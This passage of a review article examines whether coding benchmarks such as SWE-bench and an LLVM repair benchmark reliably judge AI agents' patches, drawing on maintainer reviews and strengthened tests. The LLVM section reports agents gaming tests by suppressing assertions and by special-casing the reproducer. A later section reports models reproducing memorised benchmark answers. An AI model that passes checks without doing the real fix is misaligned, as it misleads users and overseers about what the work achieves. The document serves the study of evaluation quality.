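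The gap also varies widely between projects. After the adjustment, it is 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether the pytest figure reflects the project, its tests or that reviewer's standards. With only four maintainers, choosing different people could have changed the average noticeably.

The opposite mistake, a test that rejects a good patch, would make the agents look worse than they are, because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that no maintainer would merge. METR used the 31 failing patches to check this assumption. They covered 27 issues, and only one issue had a patch that the tests rejected but the maintainer considered valid. Correcting for this rate barely changes the results, but METR did not choose the patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true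 rate of almost one in five.

### Whether newer models come closer

METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The table lists the models in order of release, though GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared within weeks of each other.

| | Patches that passed the tests (95 tasks) | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
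|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizon grows with every model when it is calculated from test results, but goes up and down when it is calculated from the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the difference in level between the two sets of horizons but not the exact figures, because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length and the curves have to extend beyond the data. The horizons in the last column also appear to use the maintainers' decisions without the adjustment, which makes them look especially short.

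METR found evidence, which it calls only suggestive, that agents are improving more slowly at writing code that maintainers would merge than at passing tests. Adjusted merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points per year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out. For scikit-learn, adjusted merge rates rose faster than test scores.

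Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post that re-analyses the merge rates, concludes that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author predicted each model's merge rate from the other models' rates. A flat line fit slightly better than METR's rising one, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 against 0.0129, or typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points. But there are only five models, and with 95 tasks each, chance alone can move a model's adjusted merge rate by about 12 points in either direction. The data are therefore consistent with a flat trend but don't establish one.

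Readers who replied to *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the five models mix Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet series with its larger Opus and a model from OpenAI, which could hide a trend within any one series. A flat merge rate can also hide progress. Claude Opus 4 turned many failed attempts into working but untidy patches, an improvement that hardly shows in the merge rate.

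According to The Decoder, METR study co-author Joel Becker pointed out that even a twofold to tenfold shortfall closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months.

Nobody seems to have repeated the study with later models. METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies that runs to 16 November 2026, includes no second maintainer review. The tests now leave little room to measure improvement. Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, reports that Claude Opus 5 passes between 90% and 98% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in every difficulty band with more than three tasks. It is not known how many of those patches a maintainer would merge.

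The closest thing to a follow-up is a new benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a patch. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as a reason for building it. They work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the criteria for the benchmark's 150 tasks. Tests and language models apply these criteria, so maintainers do not read each patch. A patch that violates any essential criterion scores zero.

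In one of their examples, the task was to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line through the new function and the rest directly. The output was the same, but any later change to the function would affect only the first line of these warnings. The maintainer had made using the function throughout the project an essential criterion, so the patch failed.

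When the benchmark came out in June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These figures are average quality scores on tasks that Lu and colleagues designed to be difficult, not shares of patches that maintainers would merge, so they can't be used to extend METR's trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the scores are also no longer current.

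## A compiler maintainer reviews patches for LLVM

SWE-bench often has only one test for the bug itself, which may explain why some wrong patches pass. LLVM, a widely used compiler for C++, Rust and other languages, seems a good place to check this, because its developers have written thousands of tests for it. In *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents try to fix LLVM bugs and asked a maintainer to review every patch that passed. The maintainer rejected almost two-thirds of them.

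### Crashes and miscompilations

A compiler turns source code into instructions a computer can run. LLVM does this in three stages. The front end translates the source code into a simpler internal language, the middle end rewrites that code to make it faster, and the back end produces machine code. Zheng and colleagues studied bugs in the middle end, whose 184 components each carry out or support optimisation.

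They collected two types of bug. In a crash, the compiler stops before it has finished. According to LLVM's guide to reporting bugs, the cause is often a failed assertion, which is a check that halts the program when something happens that its developers thought impossible. In a miscompilation, the compiler finishes normally but produces a program that behaves incorrectly. One example from the study involves a calculation like this, where |x| is the absolute value of x:

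```
m = x if |x| > 0 else 0
return |m|
```

LLVM removed the second absolute value and returned `m`, as if `m` could never be negative. If x is −1, the original code returns 1 and the optimised code returns −1.

### What a patch had to pass

The benchmark, llvm-bench, contains 334 middle-end bugs that LLVM's developers have fixed. (Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM-Bench*, use nearly the same name for a different set of 423 tasks, which they grade by tests.) The agents attempted the 229 bugs from the most recent year, 160 crashes and 69 miscompilations. After each attempt, the grading program rebuilt LLVM with the agent's patch and ran several checks:

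- Reproducers are short programs that trigger the bug. There are about 1.5 per bug.
- For miscompilations, a tool called Alive2 compares a program before and after optimisation. It tries to prove that the two behave alike for every input, and gives a counterexample if they don't.
- Regression tests check that the affected component still works. There are about 722 per bug across the whole benchmark, and more than 10,000 others are available for the rest of the middle end.

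This is much more testing than SWE-bench does, but nearly all of it covers behaviour that already worked. Only the reproducers test the reported bug, and they are about as few as the fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench. Alive2 checks every input to a given program, but it can't show that the compiler will handle other programs correctly.

The agents also had more information about the tests than they would on SWE-bench. They received the reproducers and could test their patches up to 25 times, with feedback on failures. This makes it easier to adjust a patch until it passes the tests without correctly fixing the bug.

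### How many patches the maintainer accepted

Zheng and colleagues tested five models with two agents. One, mini-SWE-agent, is a general-purpose program that works through the command line. The researchers built the other, llvm-autofix-mini, for LLVM. It pauses the compiler in a debugger near the likely fault and has the model work out the cause before editing any code. Each model made one attempt per bug with each agent.

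The maintainer labelled a patch correct if it was "semantically sound and review-worthy for LLVM". The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | mini-SWE-agent: passed | mini-SWE-agent: correct | llvm-autofix-mini: passed | llvm-autofix-mini: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19 | 4 (21%) | 28 | 9 (32%) |
| GPT-5 | 48 | 15 (31%) | 118 | 46 (39%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 5 (24%) | 33 | 12 (36%) |
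| Qwen 3 Max | 56 | 20 (36%) | 82 | 30 (37%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 89 | 33 (37%) | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Total | 233 | 77 (33%) | 285 | 107 (38%) |

The best combination, GPT-5 with llvm-autofix-mini, passed the tests on 51.5% of the bugs but had a correct patch for 20.1%. Across all ten combinations, 184 of the 518 passing patches (36%) were correct.

The review cut every score by more than half, but only two neighbouring combinations near the bottom of the ranking swapped places. The tests were therefore a fair guide for choosing between these models, even though their scores were far too high as a measure of how many bugs the models could fix.

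The review also increased llvm-autofix-mini's relative lead over mini-SWE-agent, from 22% more passing patches to 39% more correct ones. With GPT-5, it had 2.5 times as many passing patches and 3.1 times as many correct ones. DeepSeek V3.2 was the exception and did much worse with llvm-autofix-mini, mainly because it often got the format for tool calls wrong. For all five models, a higher share of passing patches were correct with llvm-autofix-mini, but each difference is small enough to be chance.

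If the difference is real, the instructions may partly explain it. The llvm-autofix-mini prompt includes an instruction to assume that all assertions are correct and to look for an earlier cause. The published mini-SWE-agent prompt has no such instruction. Every model also ran the tests less often with llvm-autofix-mini than with mini-SWE-agent (GPT-5 averaged 6.4 runs per bug instead of 9.5). This is consistent with less trial and error, although the averages include failed attempts.

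The agents did much worse on harder bugs. Zheng and colleagues call a bug easy if the developers' fix changes one function, medium if it changes several functions in one file, and hard if it changes several files. GPT-5 with llvm-autofix-mini passed the tests on 59% of the easy bugs, 35% of the medium ones and 21% of the hard ones. Across all ten combinations, about 16 patches for hard bugs passed the tests, and the maintainer accepted only one of them. Six of the combinations had no correct patch for a medium bug either. The sample of hard-bug patches is small, but the result supports the suspicion that passing the tests is weaker evidence that a patch is correct when the task is harder.

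Miscompilations were harder to fix than crashes. Before the review, the resolution rate was 13 to 14 percentage points lower for miscompilations, and GPT-4o resolved no miscompilations. Part of this difference may come from the tests, since an agent can pass them by silencing a crash without fixing its cause.

### How the wrong patches passed

Zheng and colleagues sort the mistakes into three categories.

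"ChangeAssert" means that the agent stopped an assertion from failing without correcting the fault the assertion had detected. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 inserted a line just before an assertion to exit the loop whenever the assertion would fail. The compiler no longer crashes there, but the fault that produced the bad data remains.

"WrongLocalization" means the agent changed the wrong part of the compiler. For example, GPT-5 fixed a crash by making one component tolerate an empty result from a function in another component. The fault was in the second component, so any other code that relies on the same function could still crash.

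"WrongFix" covers patches in the right place that avoid the problem, work only for the tested examples or cause new bugs. Qwen 3 Max produced a striking example in ConstraintElimination, a component that simplifies comparisons whose result is already known. If a program has just established that n is greater than 5, for instance, it doesn't need to check whether n is greater than 0. The component had simplified a comparison incorrectly, and the agent's patch amounts to this:

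```
# Specific fix for the test case
if several paths lead to this point in the program
   and one of them comes straight from the start of the function
   and the comparison has the form "n > 0":
       leave the comparison alone
```

The first line is the agent's own comment. The patch switches off the optimisation for any code that looks like the reproducer. If the same fault affects a comparison such as n > 1, the compiler will still get it wrong. The patch also blocks correct simplifications of n > 0 in other programs.

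This example shows why a compiler is easy to patch badly. A compiler that skips an optimisation still produces a correct program, only a slower one, whereas skipping a step in most software causes a visible error. Alive2 reports no error because unchanged code behaves exactly like the original. A regression test would catch the missed optimisation only if it checked for that particular one.

More of the usual testing may not help much. Compiler developers often look for bugs by generating random programs, but Zheng and colleagues left out tools that do this because, in their experience, the tools could not find bugs within a few hours.

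The maintainer judged one agent's patch correct and noted that, on the reproducer, it led to better-optimised code than the developers' reference patch. GPT-5, using llvm-autofix-mini, had fixed a miscompilation in InstCombine, a component that combines and simplifies instructions. The bug involved a label that marks the two numbers in a comparison as having the same sign. When LLVM merged two comparisons, the label could end up on one that now ran even when the signs differed. The agent's patch removes the label in those cases.

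### How much weight one reviewer can bear

A single maintainer gave all the verdicts. Zheng and colleagues point out that this is normal for the middle end, and LLVM's review policy generally requires only one approval. But the policy also states that at least one reviewer should be an expert in the affected area, and the bugs in this study are spread over 43 components, which one maintainer is unlikely to know equally well. As in METR's study, each patch received only one verdict, so the study doesn't measure how often a second maintainer would disagree.

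The reviewer could have wrongly accepted some patches and wrongly rejected others. In *Archer*, Ni and Li (2026) describe an AI reviewer they built for LLVM's optimisations. They built it because experts have too little time, which delays changes and sometimes lets subtle bugs into the compiler. Some of the 184 accepted patches may therefore be wrong. Zheng and colleagues also sorted the patches into groups to lighten the reviewer's work, which may have led the reviewer to treat similar patches alike.

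The researchers do not name the reviewer or describe any attempt to hide which agent wrote each patch. This matters most for the comparison between the two agents, because one of them is the researchers' own. They say they recruited an active LLVM maintainer, which suggests but does not confirm that the reviewer was from outside the team. The first author, Yingwei Zheng, also maintains InstCombine and related components, according to LLVM's *Update InstCombine maintainers* (2024).

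The label "correct" leaves the standard somewhat unclear. "Review-worthy" presumably means good enough to submit to the project, which is a lower standard than METR's maintainers required for merging. None of the three categories of mistake concerns style, so untidy code probably explains little of the result, but the maintainer's idea of a proper fix still matters. A patch in the wrong component might prevent every crash of a certain kind, and a patch that disables an optimisation still leaves the compiler producing correct programs. LLVM's developers have good reasons to reject both, but neither is wrong in the same way as a function that returns the wrong answer.

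Unlike METR, Zheng and colleagues did not mix in merged human patches to measure how strict the reviewer was. If the reviewer had accepted only 68% of such patches, as METR's maintainers did, the same adjustment would raise the share of passing patches that are correct from 36% only to 52%.

Reviewers accepted fewer than half of the developers' own first attempts without further bug fixes. The 36% looks less poor beside that figure, but the comparison is rough. The developers' figure covers all the bugs in the benchmark, while the 36% covers only those where an agent's patch passed, most of them easy. On all 229 bugs, even the best combination was correct only a fifth of the time. The faults that reviewers found in the developers' drafts may also have been smaller than the ones that got agents' patches rejected.

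The models could have seen some of the developers' fixes during training, but there is little sign that this inflated the results. Developers fixed 14 of the bugs after GPT-5's release. With llvm-autofix-mini, GPT-5 produced patches that passed the tests for 12 of these bugs, and 4 of those patches were correct, a share close to its overall 39%.

All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is more informative. With llvm-autofix-mini, the number of correct patches rose from 9 to 46, and the share of test-passing patches that were correct rose from 32% to 39%. But because GPT-5 passed the tests much more often, the number of wrong patches that passed also rose, from 19 to 72.

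## Stronger tests as a second check: UTBoost and SWE-ABS

Maintainers would have to review each new agent's patches from scratch, but a benchmark can reuse its tests. Several teams have therefore had language models write extra tests, known as strengthened tests, to catch wrong patches. Many patches that used to count as successes fail these tests, but people still have to check that the tests are fair.

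### UTBoost

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark. The model read the issue and the developers' tests, picked the files, functions and lines where new tests belonged, and made 61 attempts at writing them. UTBoost then ran the new tests on the reference patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests. Whenever the results differed, two of the researchers read the tests and the patches and agreed on whether the original tests had been too weak.

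One of the weak tests belongs to seaborn, a library for statistical charts. The issue was a request to make a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values handle missing data. The developers' fix drops every pair with a missing value. An IBM agent's patch removes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. The developers' test deletes x and y from the same rows, so the lengths always match and the patch passes. The patch fails the new test, which includes a pair with only x missing.

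Yu and colleagues found 36 issues with insufficient tests, 26 in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite (13 are in both). For the Verified issues, 92 of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests (15.7%) failed the new ones. For the Lite issues, 170 of 599 such patches (28.4%) failed. These percentages cover only issues whose tests were already known to be weak, so they aren't estimates of the share of all passing patches that are wrong.

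The study's total is higher, at 345 wrong patches, because it also counts those found by correcting a second kind of error. SWE-bench's grading program reads test results from a text log, and it often misread entries that ran over two lines. For one Django test, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such mistakes affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. Correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified, almost as many as the new tests did, and 64 in Lite. Some patches were caught both ways, so counting each patch once gives 169 in Verified and 176 in Lite.

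The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led devlo by 0.8 percentage points at the top of the Verified leaderboard, but seven of its patches and three of devlo's no longer counted as passing, which left the two tied at 53.6%.

### How SWE-ABS builds its tests

Two of the UTBoost researchers, Boxi Yu and Pinjia He, went much further with a larger team in *SWE-ABS*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. This time the model was GPT-5, and it could see the reference patch. The procedure has two stages. The first looks for code that the tests never run:

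1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, and writes new tests for unusual cases. The reference patch must pass them.
2. GPT-5 looks for tests that depend on incidental details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. The researchers call this decoupling.
3. A program identifies the lines of code connected to the fix, a technique known as program slicing. It starts from the lines the reference patch changed and follows the variables in both directions, to the lines that set their values and the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class.
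4. A coverage tool records which of these lines the tests run. GPT-5 receives a list of the missed lines and writes tests that reach them.

Running a line doesn't show that it works for every input. The `initials` function has a single line of working code, which both of its tests run, yet the double-space patch passes them. The second stage therefore invents wrong patches, which software testers call mutants:

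1. GPT-5 writes up to two patches per issue that are subtly wrong but pass the developers' tests.
2. Language models vote three times on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. When the researchers labelled 100 mutants themselves, they agreed with the models on 98.
3. If a wrong mutant also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.
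4. If a mutant that behaves just like the reference patch fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

In one case, the bug was that the astronomy library astropy accepted only capital letters in a file format that ignores case. A mutant recognised "NO" and "no" as the marker for missing data, but not "No". It passed the existing tests because they used only "NO" and "no".

Most of the drop in agents' resolution rates comes from the simplest step. The tests from GPT-5's first attempt lower the rates by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Adding the search for missed lines increases the drop to 11.3 points, and adding the mutants increases it to 14.6. A better model with access to the reference patch may therefore explain much of the improvement over UTBoost.

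### What the new tests reject

SWE-ABS's strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They rejected at least one patch on 251 of the 500 issues (50.2%). UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, on 10 issues.

The following agents show how unevenly the scores fell:

| Agent | Original score | Score with strengthened tests | Rank |
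|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1 → 5 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2 → 1 |
| Sonar Foundation Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 64.2% | 8 → 2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 71.8% | 61.2% | 20 → 11 |
| Warp (June 2025 version) | 71.0% | 52.6% | 26 → 30 |

All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Even UTBoost's 105 rejections moved 24 of the 30. The size of the losses is more informative than the changes in rank. Warp lost 18.4 points and OpenHands only 10.6, although they had started less than a point apart. On a separate leaderboard of 29 models that work only through the command line, where the original scores ranged from 8% to 74%, no model moved more than three places. As in the LLVM study, the original tests ranked models fairly well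 when their scores were far apart.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. *SWE-ABS* also covers 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require larger changes in several programming languages. The strengthened tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 97 of these tasks and lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points. The researchers chose only tasks that at least one agent had passed, so the 97 out of 150 isn't directly comparable with the 251 out of 500.

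### The password example

The main example in *SWE-ABS* comes from Django (task django-10973). Django can open PostgreSQL's command-line program for a user, and it has to pass on the database password. The issue asked Django to do this through an environment variable called PGPASSWORD, a named value that one program hands to another when it starts it. The relevant lines of the two patches, slightly simplified, are:

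```python
# Developers' patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

# Agent's patch
if passwd:
    env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd
```

The only difference is `str()`, which turns a value into text. The developers' test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so both patches pass. But if someone enters the password as the number 123456, without quotation marks, the agent's patch tries to set the environment variable to a number, and Python raises an error because it accepts only text there. The strengthened tests include a numeric password, and 25 patches that had passed now fail, including one from the top-ranked agent.

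It is less clear that these 25 patches are wrong. In the original request to Django's developers, *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring says that the change would simplify the code and make it more reliable, but doesn't mention passwords that aren't text. The requirement to handle such passwords comes from the reference patch. If Django accepted numeric passwords before the change, the patches broke something that worked; otherwise, they lack a sensible precaution that nobody had asked for.

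Other rejections are much easier to defend. In Sphinx, an agent had to change how the program prints Python expressions such as `A[1, 2]`. Its patch also turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. A reviewer could reject that without knowing what the developers intended.

### Why the tests can ask for too much

A strengthened test must pass with the reference patch, but it may check behavior that the issue doesn't require. If a new test fails with that patch, GPT-5 is instructed to adjust the inputs or expected outputs until it passes. So when the model's reading of the issue conflicts with the developers' code, the finished test matches the code and may enforce an arbitrary choice or even a bug. For example, the SymPy patch appears to write an empty tuple as `(,)`, so a test based on it could reject an agent's patch that writes the tuple correctly.

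One over-strict test was for pytest, which crashed when displaying certain test data. The developers switched to a safer display function and limited its output to 42 characters instead of the default 240. The issue was only about the crash, but a generated test also enforced the 42-character limit.

The automatic safeguards against over-strict tests are weak. Decoupling relies on the model that wrote the tests to find its own mistakes, and it happens before GPT-5 writes the tests for missed lines. The second stage can loosen a test only if it has a correct patch that the test rejects. But GPT-5 is instructed to write wrong patches, so correct ones appear only by accident. The published example differs from the reference patch only in a missing comment, so it would pass every test the reference patch passes and could never reveal an over-strict one.

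The researchers therefore inspected the tests for all 500 issues by hand. For 53 issues, they found tests tied to details of the reference patch, and they repaired or removed those checks. The 19.78% figure comes from the repaired tests.

*SWE-ABS* presents the 53 issues as a false rejection rate of 10.6%, but this is a share of issues, not of correct patches. The 53 also include issues whose tests reject nothing. It is more useful to look at the results without the 53 issues, where the tests reject 1,683 patches on 206 issues instead of 2,184 patches on 251. So 45 of the 251 issues (18%) needed manual repairs, and they account for 23% of all rejections. Even if all of those rejections were unfair, the other tests would still reject 15% of the passing patches.

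The study gives no measure of agreement for this inspection. Two researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and attributed 82 of them to faulty logic or incomplete fixes. The conference slides for *SWE-ABS* give a somewhat different breakdown and a kappa of 0.67 for agreement on the type of error. None of the named types covers a correct patch that failed an over-strict test, so the sorting is little evidence of how many rejections were mistaken. A later study, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), re-checked 90 of the labels and changed 11, eight of them from wrong to correct.

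The 19.78% is also hard to compare with Wang and colleagues' 11%, which comes from older agents and counts undecided patches as correct. A patch either passes or fails a strengthened test, so the 2,184 rejected patches probably include some that Wang and colleagues would have left undecided.

The tests can therefore do part of a reviewer's work, for about $2.50 per issue in model fees. But, as with PatchDiff, someone still has to decide whether each difference from the reference patch is a fault, and the tests don't check readability or project conventions.

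### TestJack

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, try to avoid over-strict tests by taking the requirements from the task description. They still use the reference patch, but only to confirm that each new test has the right expected result. Unlike SWE-ABS, their system also looks at each agent's patch before it writes the tests:

1. An agent running on GPT-5.5 splits the task description into separate requirements and notes which ones the existing tests check.
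2. It searches the patch for code that the tests never run, answers written directly into the code, and other faults.
3. It writes a test for each suspected fault. The agent's patch must fail the test and the reference patch must pass it.
4. A second agent compares the tests with the task description, under instructions not to infer requirements from the reference patch. It discards tests that ask for more than the description does.

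A patch counts as wrong if it fails at least one of the remaining tests.

In one example, the task description asked for a new database column in the music server Navidrome to store a list of each album's image files. An agent running on GPT-5.6 wrote code that used the column but never created it. The patch passed because the benchmark's only selected test checks whether the program finds the image files on disk. The project's existing tests fail with the message "no such column", but the benchmark doesn't run them. Running all the developers' tests, as Wang and colleagues advise, would have caught this patch.

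Yao and colleagues checked 4,487 passing patches from five benchmarks. The total below includes two small benchmarks with 83 passing patches between them.

| Benchmark | Passing patches | Judged wrong | Resolution rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) | 45.7% → 25.8% |
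| All five | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) | 50.6% → 33.2% |

The overall 34.4% mostly reflects DeepSWE, which supplied four-fifths of the patches judged wrong. DeepSWE uses tasks and tests written from scratch, partly to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests. The high rate suggests that careful test writing is not enough when a task has many requirements.

For SWE-bench Verified, 7.6% is far below the 19.78% in *SWE-ABS*. All 805 patches came from GPT-5.6, which is newer than any of the models that produced the 11,041 patches and may make fewer mistakes. The stricter rule about what counts as a requirement probably contributes to the gap too, since a short issue gives a reviewer few requirements to check a patch against. Comparing the two studies doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

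Yao and colleagues also applied the SWE-ABS method to DeepSWE and the two small benchmarks. It rejected 248 patches, and their own patch-by-patch check, TestJack, agreed with only half of those rejections. This comparison of two automatic methods doesn't measure accuracy, because a language model makes the final decision in TestJack and the study reports no human check of its verdicts.

The same disagreement appeared when the researchers tried to save money by reusing tests. They checked a few patches per task thoroughly and ran the resulting tests on all the others. This cut the cost by 85% and found 72% of the patches that the full check had judged wrong, but the full check confirmed only about half of the cheaper method's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions.

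To deal with vague task descriptions, they propose a rule for requirements that a description only implies. If most of the models that passed a task miss such a requirement, the omission counts as a fault in the description rather than in the patches. The rule may excuse a mistake that most models share, and it is of little use for their SWE-bench Verified patches because those all come from one model.

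One DeepSWE task shows why a rule like this is necessary. It asked for a setting that records whether a text window is "following the end" of a log as new lines arrive, but didn't define the term for a window with automatic scrolling turned off. The reference patch reports that such a window is not following the end, while all 30 agent patches report that it is, because the window is showing the last line. Both readings make sense, and a test based on the reference patch would fail all 30. Yao and colleagues recommend adding a sentence to the task description instead.

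## Tests that reject correct patches: OpenAI's audits

Over-strict tests fail correct patches, which makes agents look worse than they are and distorts measurements of AI judges. Suppose 100 patches fail the tests, but 20 of them are correct, and a judge accepts only those 20. The judge has made no mistakes, but a researcher who relies on the test results will record a false acceptance rate of 20%.

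In 2026 OpenAI published two audits that looked for tests that reject correct patches. After the first it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and after the second it withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every flaw they reported. In the Latent Space interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Olivia Watkins said she believed the reviewers could also see the models' solutions. She thought bad tests were much easier to find that way than by reading the task alone.

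The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%):

- In 49 tasks, the tests enforce details of the code that the issue doesn't specify. OpenAI calls these tests narrow.
- In 26 tasks, the tests check features that the issue doesn't mention. OpenAI calls these tests wide.
- The other 7 tasks have miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI says in its summary that all 82 tasks have tests that reject correct solutions, but the breakdown clearly supports this only for the first 75, or 54% of the tasks audited.

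One of the wide tests checks a SymPy function, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. The issue given to the models describes only one bug, that the function misses the answer 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers' pull request fixed this along with two other issues in the same function, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the bug they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

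### An example: the name of a function

OpenAI's main example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code (task pylint-4551). Part of pylint, called pyreverse, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. The issue complains that it ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds:

```python
class C(object):
    def __init__(self, a: str = None):
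        self.a = a
```

Here `str` marks `a` as text, and the user wants the diagram to show this. The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation` to read the hints, and their test file contains this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

Suppose an agent writes the same function but names it `read_type_hint`. The diagram is now correct, but Python can't import `get_annotation`. It stops with an error before any test in the file can check the diagram, so the agent fails.

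The task got past both OpenAI's screening in 2024 and the filter that Jimenez and colleagues had designed for such cases.

### Why 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark

OpenAI's figure of at least 59.4% flawed tasks describes a sample of tasks that models had failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* misreported it as a share of the whole benchmark. A strong model can fail a task because it can't solve the problem or because the tests reject a good solution, so unfair tests are more common among failed tasks than in the full benchmark. The survey *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that OpenAI's sample shows how tests go wrong but that measuring how often they do would require a representative sample.

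The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the 75 with narrow or wide tests make up 15%. If the reviewers were right, these are minimum figures, because OpenAI did not review the other 362 tasks and a test that accepts o3's patch may still reject a different correct one. Both figures are well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark, as reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

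*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) did examine all 500 tasks, using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as judges. Aggarwal and Hu gave the models the issue and the tests, but not the reference patch or any agent's results. They flagged a task if both models judged that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. Among tasks that human reviewers had already classified, this method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those without. Those tasks were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline ones.

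The judges flagged 117 tasks (23%). They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 leading agents had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had solved. An audit limited to the unsolved tasks would therefore have greatly overestimated the rate for the whole benchmark.

Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests for the flagged tasks while keeping every requirement that the issue settled. They re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue itself, and 1,331 (61%) now passed. Counting all 1,331 as correct would raise each agent's score by 7 to 12 percentage points.

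That is an upper limit, because loosened tests can let wrong patches pass. When the researchers made the model loosen tests on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected were incomplete fixes. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges, so the second step is not an independent check of the first.

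*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a more direct check of SWE-Gym, a set of training tasks. For each suspicious test, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the task description but differed from the reference patch in the disputed detail. They then ran the tests on it. In 810 of the confirmed cases, patches from both Claude and GPT agents failed. These failures prove that the tests reject a specific alternative, but not that the alternative is correct.

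### Memorised answers

A model can pass an over-strict test if it has memorized the missing detail from its training data. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django's tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

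OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get the models to reveal them. Other models judged how much each reply revealed and, in the strongest cases, whether GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from astropy's code word for word, and Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and fix from its ID number alone.

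This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It doesn't show how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published selected examples but no estimate of the share of tasks each model remembered. OpenAI says models that had seen a task were more likely to solve it, but doesn't say how much more likely.

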